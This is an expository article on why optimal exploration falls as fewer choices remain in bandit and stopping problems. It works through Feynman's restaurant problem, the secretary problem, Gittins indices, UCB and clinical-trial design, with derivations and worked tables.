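# How a shrinking time horizon lowers optimal exploration in bandit and stopping problems

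## What are bandit and stopping problems, and what does "exploring less" mean?

Bandit and stopping problems are overlapping classes of mathematical problems about choosing in sequence among options of uncertain quality. Statisticians, economists and computer scientists study their solutions, and psychologists use them as laboratory tasks. Both involve a trade-off between exploration and exploitation. To explore is to choose an option partly or wholly to gain information, giving up some expected immediate reward. To exploit is to choose the option that looks best on present evidence. Information gained by exploring is useful only in later choices, so one would expect exploration to be worth less when few choices remain. This is mostly true in the standard models, though it depends on the model and on what "less exploration" means.

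In the late 1970s, the physicist Richard Feynman had lunch with his friend Ralph Leighton at a Thai restaurant in Glendale, California. Leighton could not decide between the ginger chicken, his favourite so far, and a new dish that might be even better. Feynman turned this everyday choice into a mathematical problem and solved it, but never published the answer. Leighton kept the handwritten notes, which Christian, Russek and Griffiths (2026) deciphered decades later in *Resolving Feynman's restaurant problem reveals optimal solutions and human strategies*. In their version, a visitor spends a fixed number of nights in a city and each night either tries a new restaurant or returns to the best one so far. Finding an excellent restaurant is worth more on the first night than on the last, because the visitor can return to it for the rest of the stay.

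### Expected value, prior, posterior and horizon

The expected value of an option is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. A ticket that pays 10 pounds with probability 0.3, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 3 pounds.

Often the chooser does not know the probabilities either. A prior is the chooser's beliefs, expressed as probabilities, about how good an option might be before trying it, and a posterior is those beliefs updated with results. Suppose a doctor has a new treatment and considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. The average of that prior is 50%. Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, explain that a prior of this type counts as a certain number of imaginary patients, here two, whom the doctor pools with the real ones. If the treatment then works for three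 of the first four patients, the posterior average is (2 × 0.5 + 3) / (2 + 4), or about 67%. That is lower than the raw 75% because, with only four patients, the prior still moves the estimate noticeably towards 50%. After four hundred patients, its effect would be negligible.

The horizon is the number of choices that remain, including the present one, so it is one on the visitor's last night. Because the horizon is measured in choices rather than time, a month with a single decision has a shorter horizon than an afternoon with twenty.

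### Three families of problem

In search with recall, the chooser looks at options one at a time, learns exactly how good each one is from a single look, and can return to any option seen earlier. The restaurant problem is an example. Each restaurant has a fixed value between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the visitor wants the largest total over all the nights. The best policy is to try new restaurants until one beats a threshold, which falls as the nights run out, and then to stay with that one. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) analyses an older and more famous version, in which a searcher called Pandora pays a fee to open each closed box and finally keeps only the best prize. The restaurant problem has both a binding time horizon and rewards that arrive during the search, which Weitzman listed among the things his model leaves out.

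Weitzman's opening example also shows why the option with the best expected value is not always the best one to explore first. A firm can develop a technology called alpha, which will save it either 100 or 55, or one called omega, which will save it 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. It will use only one of them. After development costs and interest, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the firm does slightly better by starting with omega (56.3) than with alpha (55.9), because it can stop searching if omega succeeds and can still develop alpha if omega fails.

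The multi-armed bandit problem adds noise to the rewards. The name refers to a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the basic version, which has a fixed number of options, called arms, and a known number of rounds. In each round the player chooses one arm and receives a reward drawn at random from that arm's distribution, which never changes. The player learns nothing about the other arms in that round, and wants the largest total reward. A good arm can give a low reward once, so one pull is weak evidence, and the player may have reason to return to an arm that currently looks inferior. The original application was medical trials, where doctors want to find out which drug works while harming as few patients as possible. A more recent one is a news site that picks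 a headline for each visitor and counts clicks. For one version of the problem, the optimal rule is to calculate a number for each arm, called the Gittins index, and play the arm with the highest index.

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews a known number of applicants for one post, in random order. After each interview, the employer can rank everyone seen so far but has no other measure of quality. The employer must accept or reject each applicant on the spot, cannot call back anyone already rejected, and succeeds only by hiring the best applicant of all. *Who Solved the Secretary Problem?* (Ferguson, 1989) lists these conditions and traces the first printed version to Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* in February 1960. The best-known result is the 37% rule: the employer passes over roughly the first 37% of a long list, then hires the next applicant who is better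 than all of them. These early interviews are the exploration, and their only drawback is that the employer may reject the best applicant.

Search with recall and the secretary problem are both stopping problems, in which the chooser must decide when to stop looking. A bandit is usually more than a stopping problem, because the player can switch back and forth between exploring and exploiting. However, a bandit with one uncertain arm and one arm with a known payoff is a stopping problem. Pulling the known arm gives no new information, so a player who has good reason to leave the uncertain arm has no reason to return to it later and only has to decide when to leave.

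| Problem | Noise in payoffs | Return to earlier options | What counts | The end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search with recall: restaurants | None | Yes | Sum over all nights | Known number of nights |
| Search with recall: Pandora's boxes | None | Yes | Best prize only, minus fees | No deadline |
| Multi-armed bandit | Yes | Yes | Sum over all rounds | Known in the basic version |
| Secretary problem | None, but the employer sees only ranks | No | One hire, and only if the best | Known number of applicants |

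As Christian and colleagues point out, the restaurant problem differs from the bandit problem mainly in its lack of noise. It therefore shows the effect of a horizon most clearly, because nobody has to explore just to measure something more accurately.

Many problems combine features from different rows. In 1875 Arthur Cayley published a lottery puzzle in which a person draws a ticket, looks at it, and either keeps it or throws it away and draws again, up to a fixed number of draws. As in the secretary problem, there is no recall, but the person receives the ticket's actual value. With tickets worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 pounds, the best strategy earns an average of 2.50 pounds with one draw and about 3.17 with two. Ferguson does not call this a secretary problem because he reserves that name for problems in which the payoff depends only on ranks. The distinction matters because someone who gains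 only from the very best option has no use for a good second-best and will hold out for longer.

Recall can also be partial. Ferguson describes how the astronomer Johannes Kepler, widowed in 1611, considered eleven possible wives over nearly two years. Friends persuaded him to propose to the fourth candidate instead of the fifth, but the fourth had waited too long and refused. He eventually chose the fifth.

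The end may also be uncertain. Stallard and colleagues consider a treatment that doctors will use until something better replaces it, with the same chance of replacement after every patient. This is mathematically equivalent to having no end but counting each patient slightly less than the one before. The discount factor is the weight on a reward one round later, and it can be read as the chance that the next round takes place. A discount factor of 0.99 corresponds to 100 patients on average. The expected number of patients still to come is the same after every patient, so the horizon does not shrink over time, although a lower discount factor makes it shorter throughout.

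### Three meanings of "exploring less"

"Exploring less" can mean being less likely to explore at the next choice, making fewer exploratory choices in total, or devoting a smaller share of all choices to exploring. Writers often switch between these meanings, even though one measure can fall while another rises.

Two visitors follow the optimal rule for choosing restaurants, one in town for 7 nights and the other for 28. Both have to try somewhere new on the first night. On the second night, the thresholds that Christian and colleagues derive imply a 71% chance that the one-week visitor should try another new restaurant, against 84% for the four-week visitor. Over the whole stay, the one-week visitor tries 2.7 new restaurants on average and the four-week visitor 5.3. The one-week visitor explores less by both measures, but new restaurants take up a larger share of the shorter stay, about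 39% of nights compared with 19%.

Clinical trials show the same pattern on a larger scale. Stallard and colleagues consider a standard treatment that succeeds half the time and a new one that is equally likely to have any success rate. Only 100 patients will ever need treatment. Doctors test the new treatment on some of them, then give the rest whichever treatment looks better. The best trial has 9 patients. For larger populations, the optimal trial size grows only with the square root of the population. In this example, their approximation is the square root itself, which gives 10 patients for a population of 100 (close to the exact 9) and 100 patients for a population of 10,000. Shrinking the population from 10,000 to 100 therefore cuts the trial to a tenth of its size but raises its share of all patients from 1% to 10%. The chance that the next patient gets the new treatment stays the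 same, because both trials begin with it.

This happens because a decision-maker usually learns the most from the first few trials of an unknown option. Those trials can be worthwhile even when the horizon is fairly short, and as the horizon lengthens, the number of worthwhile trials grows more slowly than the total number of choices. This pattern has exceptions. If the standard treatment succeeded 60% of the time and only one patient remained, the doctor should not try the new treatment at all, so the share of choices spent exploring would also be zero.

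The horizon's effect on the chance of exploring at the next choice is hard to isolate within a single run, because the horizon shrinks as evidence accumulates. A visitor who stops trying new restaurants halfway through the month may be doing so because less time is left, or because they have found an excellent one. Psychologists therefore try to vary the horizon while holding the evidence fixed. In the Horizon Task, as *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* describes it, participants play many short games with two slot machines. The experimenters dictate the first four draws of each game, either two from each machine or three from one and one from the other. Participants then get one free choice in some games and several in others. Because they have seen comparable evidence in both, any systematic difference in the first free choice must come from the horizon.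 *Exploration heuristics decrease during youth* takes the same approach with an apple-picking game, comparing the first pick under a short horizon with the first of six.

Results from one exploration task may not carry over to another. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, gave 678 people eleven measures of exploration, seven from behavioural tasks and four from questionnaires. Most of the behavioural measures correlated too weakly with one another, or with the questionnaires, to count as measures of the same thing. People were fairly consistent within a task, however. Among the 254 who came back a month later, the rate of switching between arms in a bandit task correlated at 0.51 with their earlier rate. The study measured differences between people, so a shorter horizon could still reduce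 exploration in all of these tasks. But someone who often switches arms in a bandit task may still settle early in a secretary problem, and evidence about the horizon has to come from each kind of task separately.

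## Why is trying something new worth less when few choices remain?

In the restaurant problem, trying somewhere new means giving up a night at the best place found so far, and a better find helps only on the nights that remain. Under Feynman's exact rule, a visitor with n nights left, including tonight, should try a new restaurant if the best one so far is worth less than √n/(√n + 1), and otherwise return to the best one every remaining night.

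### Settling now or trying one more

Restaurant values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the city has more restaurants than the visitor has nights. Let b be the value of the best restaurant so far. A visitor who settles on it now gets b on each of the n remaining nights, for a total of nb.

Suppose the visitor instead tries one new restaurant tonight and then settles. Tonight's meal is worth 1/2 on average. From tomorrow, the visitor goes to the better of the two places. With probability b the new one is worse, and the visitor goes back to b. With probability 1 − b it is better, and its value then lies somewhere between b and 1, averaging (1 + b)/2. The better of the two is therefore worth b × b + (1 − b)(1 + b)/2 on average, which simplifies to (1 + b²)/2. The total is

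1/2 + (n − 1)(1 + b²)/2.

Subtracting nb gives the gain from trying one more restaurant:

[n(1 − b)² − b²] / 2.

This is positive when √n(1 − b) is greater than b, or in other words when b is less than √n/(√n + 1).

| Nights left | Threshold | Chance that a new restaurant beats it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.586 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.691 | 31% |
| 10 | 0.760 | 24% |
| 28 | 0.841 | 16% |
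| 100 | 0.909 | 9% |

On the last night, the threshold is the quality of an average restaurant, because there are no later nights to use a discovery. The threshold changes more slowly further from the end. Cutting the stay from 100 nights to 50 lowers it by only 0.03, while cutting it from two nights to one lowers it by 0.09.

Christian and colleagues prove that Feynman's rule is optimal. They also show that a rule other psychologists derived in 2020, for options valued on a discrete scale, turns into Feynman's as the scale becomes finer.

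### The parts of the gain

The same gain can be written in a way that separates the cost of exploring from its benefit:

(1 − b) × (1 − b)/2 × (n − 1) − (b − 1/2).

The first factor is the chance that the new restaurant is better, the second is the average improvement if it is, and the third is the number of later nights on which the visitor can go back. The last term is the expected loss tonight. For a given b, only the third factor shrinks as the end approaches, because the number of nights appears nowhere else.

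Suppose a visitor's best restaurant so far is worth 0.75. A new one would be worth 0.25 less tonight, on average. It has a 25% chance of being better, by an average of 0.125, so the expected improvement is about 0.031 for each later night. The visitor needs eight later nights to make up that loss, or nine including tonight. With 28 nights left, exploring gains 0.59 on average. With five left and everything else the same, it loses 0.125.

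A higher b changes every part of the calculation except the number of nights. If the best restaurant so far is worth 0.875 instead of 0.75, the expected loss from trying a new one tonight rises to 0.375, and both the chance and the average size of an improvement halve. The visitor then needs 49 nights to break even instead of nine. A visitor who finds a very good restaurant early may therefore stop exploring even with many nights left.

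When b is below 1/2, a new restaurant is the better bet for tonight alone, so the visitor would try one even without considering future meals. Exploring requires a sacrifice tonight only once the visitor has found an above-average restaurant.

### Why one step of look-ahead is enough

The comparison so far covers only settling now and trying exactly one more restaurant before settling. A visitor has many other options, such as trying three more, or settling for a few nights and then exploring again.

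Alternating between new restaurants and a favourite never helps. Suppose someone plans to return to their favourite tonight and try a new place tomorrow. If they swap the two nights, they still visit the same new restaurant, but they can spend the second night at whichever place proved better. They can always make this swap, because a meal at a familiar restaurant teaches them nothing that could change tomorrow's plan. Repeating the swap moves all the new restaurants to the start of the trip, so the best policy switches from exploring to exploiting at most once. Gottlieb makes the same observation in *Feynman's restaurant problem* about a variant, devised in 2004, in which a diner orders dishes from a menu and learns only whether each new dish is the best so far.

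If one more restaurant is not worth trying, several more are not worth trying either. The best value found so far, b, never falls, since the visitor can always go back, and the threshold only falls as nights pass. Once b reaches the threshold, it therefore stays above it, and the one-step comparison favours settling on every later night, however good or bad the next restaurant is.

Stopping problems with this property are called monotone. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter of Ferguson's textbook on optimal stopping, proves that one-step look-ahead is optimal for every monotone problem with a finite horizon. The proof works backwards from the last night, when there are no later choices for the comparison to leave out. If the comparison favours settling on the second-last night, it will also favour settling on the last. A visitor who explored on the second-last night would therefore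 settle on the next, and the comparison already shows that this plan is no better than settling immediately. The same argument applies to each earlier night.

If the comparison favours exploring, at least one plan that starts with a new restaurant beats settling, so settling cannot be best. The true gain may be larger than the formula gives, because the visitor can explore again, but this does not change the decision.

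One-step look-ahead can fail badly in other problems. In one of the chapter's examples, the reward for stopping is 1 now, 0 after one more step and 2 after two. Someone who looks only one step ahead stops at once and gets 1 instead of 2. The restaurant problem has no such dips in reward. It also assumes that the visitor knows how restaurant values are distributed. A visitor still learning how good the city's restaurants are could take an excellent meal as a reason to expect more like it, and the threshold could go up.

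### A week in the city

In the following trip, a visitor stays for seven nights and follows the optimal rule.

| Night | Nights left | Best so far | Threshold | Choice | Value of the meal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | none | 0.726 | New | 0.40 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.710 | New | 0.65 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.65 | 0.691 | New | 0.30 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.667 | New | 0.52 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.634 | Return | 0.65 |
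| 6 | 2 | 0.65 | 0.586 | Return | 0.65 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.65 | 0.500 | Return | 0.65 |

The visitor finds the 0.65 restaurant on the second night, when it is not quite good enough. After two disappointing meals elsewhere, it is still the best so far, and the threshold has dropped below 0.65, so it is now good enough. The expected gain from trying one more new restaurant falls from 0.095 on the third night to 0.034 on the fourth, and becomes a loss of 0.028 on the fifth, only because fewer nights remain.

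The week's total is 3.82. Settling on the third night would have raised it to 4.30, but the visitor could not have known that the next two restaurants would be poor. If the third night's restaurant had been worth 0.90, the visitor would have stopped exploring immediately, this time because b had risen above the threshold.

Comparing this visitor with one whose horizon never shrinks shows how much each cause contributes. The second visitor's stay has a one in seven chance of ending after each night, so the expected number of nights left, including tonight, is always seven. Replacing n with seven in the earlier derivation gives a constant threshold of 0.726. The table gives each visitor's chance of trying somewhere new on a given night, provided that the stay lasts that long.

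| Night | Exactly seven nights | Always seven expected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 48% | 53% |
| 4 | 30% | 38% |
| 5 | 16% | 28% |
| 6 | 7% | 20% |
| 7 | 2% | 15% |

The second visitor also explores less as the week goes on, but only because they are increasingly likely to have found somewhere good. By the fourth night, this effect accounts for 62 of the 70 percentage points by which the first visitor's exploration has fallen. The shrinking horizon accounts for the other eight, and its share grows towards the end of the week.

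The lowest thresholds are also rarely used. A visitor following the optimal rule would explore on the last of seven nights only if all six earlier restaurants were below average, which happens one time in 64. For a 28-night stay, Christian and colleagues put the chance at less than one in a hundred million. In their experiment, they had to keep the values of new restaurants low to observe late decisions.

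Diners do better when they can respond to what they find. In Gottlieb's version they cannot, because learning that a dish is the best so far does not reveal how good it is, so the best plan is to fix the number of new dishes in advance. A blog post, *Feynman's Restaurant Problem* (2022), derives that number for a visitor who ranks restaurants in the same way. For a stay of D days it is √(2(D + 1)) − 1, however many restaurants the city has, which is exactly three for a seven-day stay. If values are uniform between 0 and 1, trying three places and then settling on the best gives an average total of 4.5 over the week. The threshold rule gives 4.9 and tries slightly fewer places on average. Eating at one randomly chosen restaurant all week, or at a new one every night, gives 3.5.

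Under both rules, the number of new restaurants tried grows roughly with the square root of the length of the stay. For a 28-day stay, the fixed plan includes between six and seven new restaurants, again more than the average under the threshold rule.

### When some restaurants are exceptional

The square root comes from the uniform distribution, in which no restaurant can be worth more than twice the average. The reasoning about the horizon is more general. For any distribution with average m, the visitor breaks even when

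b − m = (n − 1) × (average improvement on b),

where a new restaurant that is no better counts as an improvement of zero. The left side is the cost tonight and the right side is the later benefit. A higher b raises the first and lowers the second, so the threshold never rises as the nights run out. How high it starts depends on how likely very large values are.

Christian and colleagues solve three further cases. One is the exponential distribution with density e^(−x) and an average of 1, which has no maximum, but large values quickly become rare. The average improvement is e^(−b), and the threshold is 1 + W((n − 1)/e), where W is the Lambert W function. W(y) is the number w for which w × e^w equals y.

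Their power law has density 2/x³ for values of 1 or more, and an average of 2. It has a heavy tail, meaning that large values become rare much more slowly. The average improvement is 1/b, so the visitor breaks even when b − 2 = (n − 1)/b. Rearranging gives (b − 1)² = n, so the threshold is √n + 1. With one night left, the threshold equals the average, 2, as it should.

The third case is a triangular distribution, in which higher values are more common than lower ones, up to a fixed maximum. The next table scales all four to an average of 50.

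| Nights left | Triangular | Uniform | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 55 | 59 | 64 | 60 |
| 5 | 60 | 69 | 86 | 81 |
| 10 | 64 | 76 | 105 | 104 |
| 28 | 68 | 84 | 137 | 157 |
| 100 | 71 | 91 | 181 | 275 |

The triangular thresholds are the lowest because, on this scale, no restaurant can be worth more than 75. The exponential thresholds are slightly higher than the power-law thresholds when two to ten nights remain, and lower when more remain.

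The size of a typical improvement explains most of the difference. Under the uniform distribution, improvements get smaller as b rises, because there is less room above it. Under the exponential distribution, a restaurant that beats the current best does so by 50 points on average, however good the current best is. Under the power law, the average margin is b itself, so a restaurant that beats the current best is, on average, twice as good. Better restaurants become rarer as b rises, but the larger improvements partly make up for that, and with enough nights left they are worth looking for.

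The high threshold leads to a long search here because values above it are uncommon. Over a 28-night stay, the optimal rule tries an average of 5.3 new restaurants under the uniform distribution, 9.5 under the exponential and 14.5 under the power law. Under the power law, the share of nights spent at new restaurants falls from 65% for a seven-night stay to 52% for a 28-night one, but it levels off at about 40% for very long stays, breaking the pattern in which the share keeps shrinking.

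The shape of the distribution still matters when there is a maximum. *Infinite Arms Bandit* (Chan and Hu, 2018) studies a bandit with an unlimited supply of arms and noisy payoffs. It shows that over many rounds the best target balances the same quantities, so that the average improvement a new arm offers over the target, multiplied by the number of rounds, equals the expected loss from trying an arm. The best target therefore depends on how common nearly perfect arms are, which the paper describes with a number, β. The chance that an arm comes within a small distance of perfection is proportional to that distance raised to the power β. The uniform distribution has β = 1. With β = 2, near-perfect arms are scarcer, and an arm is a hundred times less likely to come within a tenth of a given small distance than within the full distance.

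The number of arms worth trying grows as the number of rounds raised to the power β/(β + 1). If the horizon is a hundred times shorter, the player should try about 10 times fewer arms when β = 1, about 22 times fewer when β = 2, and only about 5 times fewer when β = 1/2. *Simple regret for infinitely many armed bandits* (2015) also finds, for a related problem, that fewer arms need trying when β is smaller. When good options are plentiful, a short search finds one and a longer horizon adds little to the search, but when the best options are rare, much more of the search is worthwhile only if the player has time to use what it finds.

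## How does the horizon enter when results are noisy?

Feynman's visitor learns exactly how good a restaurant is in one night, but a doctor learns much less about a new treatment from one patient. The doctor has to decide how many times to try the treatment and after how many failures to abandon it. In bandit problems the horizon affects these decisions through the index, which plays the same role as the restaurant threshold and also falls as the end approaches.

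### One uncertain arm against a sure payoff

The simplest noisy problem has one uncertain arm and one arm with a known payoff that is the same every round. Lattimore (2016), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits the solution to a 1956 paper by Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. The player should pull the uncertain arm while its index exceeds the known payoff, then take the known payoff in every remaining round. The index is the known payoff per round at which the player would be indifferent between taking it from now on and trying the uncertain arm with the option to switch to it later. It depends only on the number of rounds left and the player's beliefs about the uncertain arm.

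For short horizons, the index is easy to calculate by hand. Suppose the uncertain arm yields 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the player considers every success rate equally likely. Let λ be the sure payoff. With one round left, the player has no use for information and compares λ with the uncertain arm's expected payoff of 1/2, so the index is 1/2.

With two rounds left, the player can pull once and see what happens. A success, which has probability 1/2, raises the estimated success rate to 2/3, and the player pulls again. A failure lowers the estimate to 1/3, and the player takes λ instead. Compared with taking λ in both rounds, this plan gains

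(1/2 − λ) + 1/2 × (2/3 − λ).

The gain is zero when λ is 5/9, or about 0.556. The player would therefore turn down a sure payoff of 0.55 to try an arm that pays 0.5 on average, because the player can return to the sure payoff in the second round if the first result is bad and stay with the arm if it is good.

With three or four rounds left, the index still comes from a plan that stops at the first failure. Under the uniform prior, the first k pulls all succeed with probability 1/(k + 1), so a player who follows this plan with n rounds left expects 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n + 1) successes from 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n pulls. The index is the expected number of successes divided by the expected number of pulls.

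| Rounds left | Expected successes | Expected pulls | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 3/2 | 5/9 = 0.556 |
| 3 | 13/12 | 11/6 | 13/22 = 0.591 |
| 4 | 77/60 | 25/12 | 77/125 = 0.616 |

With five rounds left, the player has to tolerate a little more failure before abandoning the arm. After three successes and then a failure, the player estimates a success rate of 2/3, which is above the index of 0.636, so pulling the arm once more is worthwhile.

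With a lower sure payoff, the player can tolerate some failures even in a four-round game. The next table shows every situation that can arise under the optimal rule when the sure payoff is 0.55.

| Results so far | Rounds left | Index | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.616 | Pull |
| Failure | 3 | 0.400 | Stop |
| Success | 3 | 0.723 | Pull |
| Success, failure | 2 | 0.533 | Stop |
| Two successes | 2 | 0.771 | Pull |
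| Two successes, failure | 1 | 0.600 | Pull |
| Three successes | 1 | 0.800 | Pull |

Taking the sure payoff throughout would earn 2.20. The optimal rule earns 2.34 on average, even though the first pull alone loses 0.05.

Adding a fifth round changes one of these choices. After one success and one failure, the player has three rounds left instead of two. This raises the index from 0.533 to 0.556, and the player should pull again. The evidence is the same in both games, so the difference comes only from the horizon.

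For longer horizons, the calculation requires a computer. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) gives values for 40 and 80 rounds, which appear here next to the hand-calculated ones.

| Results so far | Estimated success rate | Index: 1 left | 2 left | 4 left | 40 left | 80 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.616 | 0.811 | 0.856 |
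| One success, one failure | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.533 | 0.571 | 0.724 | 0.769 |
| One success | 0.67 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.870 | 0.900 |
| One failure | 0.33 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.421 | 0.620 | 0.680 |

With 80 rounds left, an untested arm is worth trying even when the alternative is a sure payoff of 0.85. The index exceeds the estimated success rate by a bonus for what the player may learn. This bonus shrinks as rounds run out and as evidence accumulates. The first two rows have the same estimated success rate, but the arm with two observed results has the smaller bonus because the player has less to learn about it.

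### How slowly the bonus shrinks

Lattimore works out how the bonus depends on the horizon when payoffs are Gaussian, meaning that they follow a normal distribution. Each arm's payoffs have a standard deviation of 1 around an unknown mean. The player's beliefs about that mean are also normal, with average ν and variance σ². With n rounds left, the index is

ν + √(2σ² log β),

where log is the natural logarithm and β grows almost in proportion to n. More exactly, β is at most n/(log n)^(3/2). It is at least a fixed constant times the smaller of that quantity and nσ²/√(log(nσ²)). In these bounds, any logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

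In the formula, evidence lowers the bonus by reducing σ², while the horizon affects it mainly through β. If the player starts with no information about the arm, σ² is 1/T after T pulls, so the bonus falls at least roughly in proportion to 1/√T. Because β is inside a logarithm and then a square root, the horizon has a much weaker effect than evidence while many rounds remain.

| Rounds left | Bonus when σ² = 1 |
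|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 |
| 100 | 1.36 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0 |

The first three values come from Lattimore's approximation, which sets the constant in the lower bound to 1/4 and fits the true index fairly well. The last two are exact. Losing 90% of the rounds reduces the bonus by about a quarter when the player starts with 10,000 rounds and by about 40% when the player starts with 1,000, and the bonus is zero in the last round.

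The logarithm comes from the shape of the normal distribution. An arm is worth trying if there is some chance that it is much better than it looks, and with ten times as many rounds, a chance roughly ten times smaller is enough. But probability falls so quickly in the tail of a normal distribution that a mean ten times less likely is only slightly higher. The restaurant thresholds also depended on the distribution, and rose fastest with the horizon where exceptional restaurants were most common.

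A popular rule called UCB, for "upper confidence bound", has a bonus that moves in the opposite direction, growing as the rounds run out if the player leaves an arm alone. In round t, the rule adds √(2 log t / T) to the average payoff of an arm that the player has pulled T times, and the player pulls the arm with the highest total. In a problem with 1,000 rounds, an arm that has been pulled 25 times gets a bonus of about 0.61 in round 100 but 0.74 in the last round.

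| Current round | UCB bonus | Bonus in the finite-horizon index |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | about 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0 |

In the last round, UCB can therefore choose an arm with a clearly lower average, even though no rounds remain in which to use the result. If the player has pulled the leading arm in all the other 974 rounds, that arm's bonus is 0.12, and UCB chooses the arm with 25 pulls as long as its average is less than 0.62 below the leading arm's.

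UCB behaves this way because it does not use the horizon, so it has to work whether the player stops after 100 rounds or continues for a million. Its slowly growing bonus guarantees that a player who continues indefinitely keeps returning to every arm, so an early run of bad luck cannot permanently rule out the best one. When the player knows the horizon, this protection is partly wasted. In Lattimore's simulations, with 1,000 and 10,000 rounds and two, five or ten arms, the finite-horizon index lost significantly less reward than UCB in the worst case. Lattimore attributes part of the practical advantage of such rules to a bonus that disappears as the horizon approaches.

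The claim that people should explore less near the end applies to optimal or nearly optimal behaviour in these problems. An algorithm with strong mathematical guarantees can still have a bonus that encourages more exploration near the end.

### When the end could come after any round

Some processes have no fixed last round but have the same chance of ending after every round, such as the use of a medical treatment until a better one replaces it. In these processes, the discount factor γ is the chance that the next round takes place.

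The index for this case carries the name of the statistician John Gittins. As Baas, Boucherie and Braaksma (2023), in *A Sampling-Based Gittins Index Approximation*, define it, the Gittins index is the highest value that any stopping rule can achieve for the ratio

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted number of rounds before stopping).

Discounting weights a reward t rounds from now by γ^t, and it weights the round itself by the same factor. The calculation still divides expected successes by expected pulls, but with discounting in place of the deadline.

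For an untested success-or-failure arm with a uniform prior, the Gittins index is 0.703 when the discount factor is 0.9 and 0.870 when it is 0.99. These discount factors correspond to expected horizons of 10 and 100 rounds. A shorter expected horizon again makes the player less willing to try the arm. If the alternative is a sure payoff of 0.75 per round, the player should try the arm at a discount factor of 0.99 but not at 0.9.

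In this case, however, the index does not fall merely because time passes, since the expected number of remaining rounds never changes. Villar and colleagues point out that the balance between learning and earning then depends only on the results so far, whereas with a fixed end it also depends on how many rounds are left.

In one of their examples, doctors start with a uniform prior on the success rate of each of two treatments. The first treatment then works for one patient out of three, and the second for five out of ten. The estimated success rates are now 40% and 50%, but the doctors know much less about the first treatment.

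| Patients still to treat | Index: one success in three | Index: five successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.400 | 0.500 |
| Exactly 40 | 0.6067 | 0.6075 |
| Exactly 80 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| 100 on average (discount factor 0.99) | 0.673 | 0.650 |

With 80 patients left, the less tested treatment has the higher index, even though it has done worse so far. With 40 left and the same evidence, the other treatment's index is slightly higher. If the process instead has a constant 1% chance of ending after each patient, the less tested treatment has the higher index on this evidence whenever the doctors face the choice.

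Exploration will usually decline as evidence accumulates, even when the expected time remaining never shortens, as with the restaurant visitor. The date itself matters only if the chance of ending changes over time, which can raise or lower exploration.

*A Note on the Equivalence of Upper Confidence Bounds and Gittins Indices* (2019) proves that, for Gaussian arms and a discount factor very close to 1, the index approaches a percentile of the player's beliefs about the arm's mean, and that this percentile equals the discount factor. At a discount factor of 0.9999, the index is close to a value that, under those beliefs, the arm's mean has a one in 10,000 chance of exceeding. UCB therefore looks like a long-horizon approximation to the index. The approximation can be poor over shorter horizons, and according to the paper, UCB can explore wastefully when payoffs are very noisy relative to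 the time available.

### Why several uncertain arms are harder

With one uncertain arm, the index gives the optimal policy for any horizon. With several uncertain arms, Gittins proved in the 1970s that calculating an index for each arm and pulling the one with the highest index is optimal if the discount factor is constant, there is no final round, the arms are independent, and an arm changes only when the player pulls it.

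The theorem greatly reduces computation because it lets the player evaluate each arm separately. By Villar and colleagues' formulas, if the player looks 100 rounds ahead, finding an approximately optimal policy for three success-or-failure arms takes about 1.1 billion calculations when the player considers all the arms jointly. With the index, it takes 4,851 calculations, however many arms there are.

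A simplified version of the argument shows why constant discounting matters. Suppose arm A offers a block of j rounds with a total discounted reward of a, and arm B offers a block of k rounds worth b. If the player runs A first, B's block starts j rounds later, and the total is a + γ^j × b. If B goes first, the total is b + γ^k × a. Running A first is better when

a / (1 − γ^j) > b / (1 − γ^k).

Each side of the inequality involves only one arm. The discounted number of rounds in A's block is (1 − γ^j)/(1 − γ), so the inequality compares the two arms' average rewards per discounted round, which is what the index measures. The result is also the same at every date, because a delay of j rounds always multiplies a reward by γ^j. An arm keeps its index until the player next pulls it.

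With a fixed last round, an arm's index falls even while the player is using another arm, because fewer rounds remain for every arm. Changing the order of two blocks can also push part of one past the last round. The proof that the index policy is optimal therefore fails, and Lattimore gives an example in which the policy is not optimal.

The example has two Gaussian arms and two rounds. The player's belief about arm 1 has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the belief about arm 2 has a slightly higher mean and a variance of 1/2. The index of arm 1 is 0.195, and the index of arm 2 is its mean plus 0.113. A player who pulls the arm with the higher index therefore starts with arm 2 whenever its mean is above 0.082, but the optimal policy starts with arm 2 only when its mean is above 0.116.

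Suppose the average is 0.10, between the two cut-offs. Starting with arm 1 earns 0.335 over the two rounds, while following the index earns 0.318. The index of arm 1 includes a bonus of 0.195 that the player can collect only by pulling that arm in the first round, because there is no third round in which to use a result from the second. The index of arm 2 does not account for the loss of this bonus, because its definition assumes that the alternative is a sure payoff, which would still be available in the second round.

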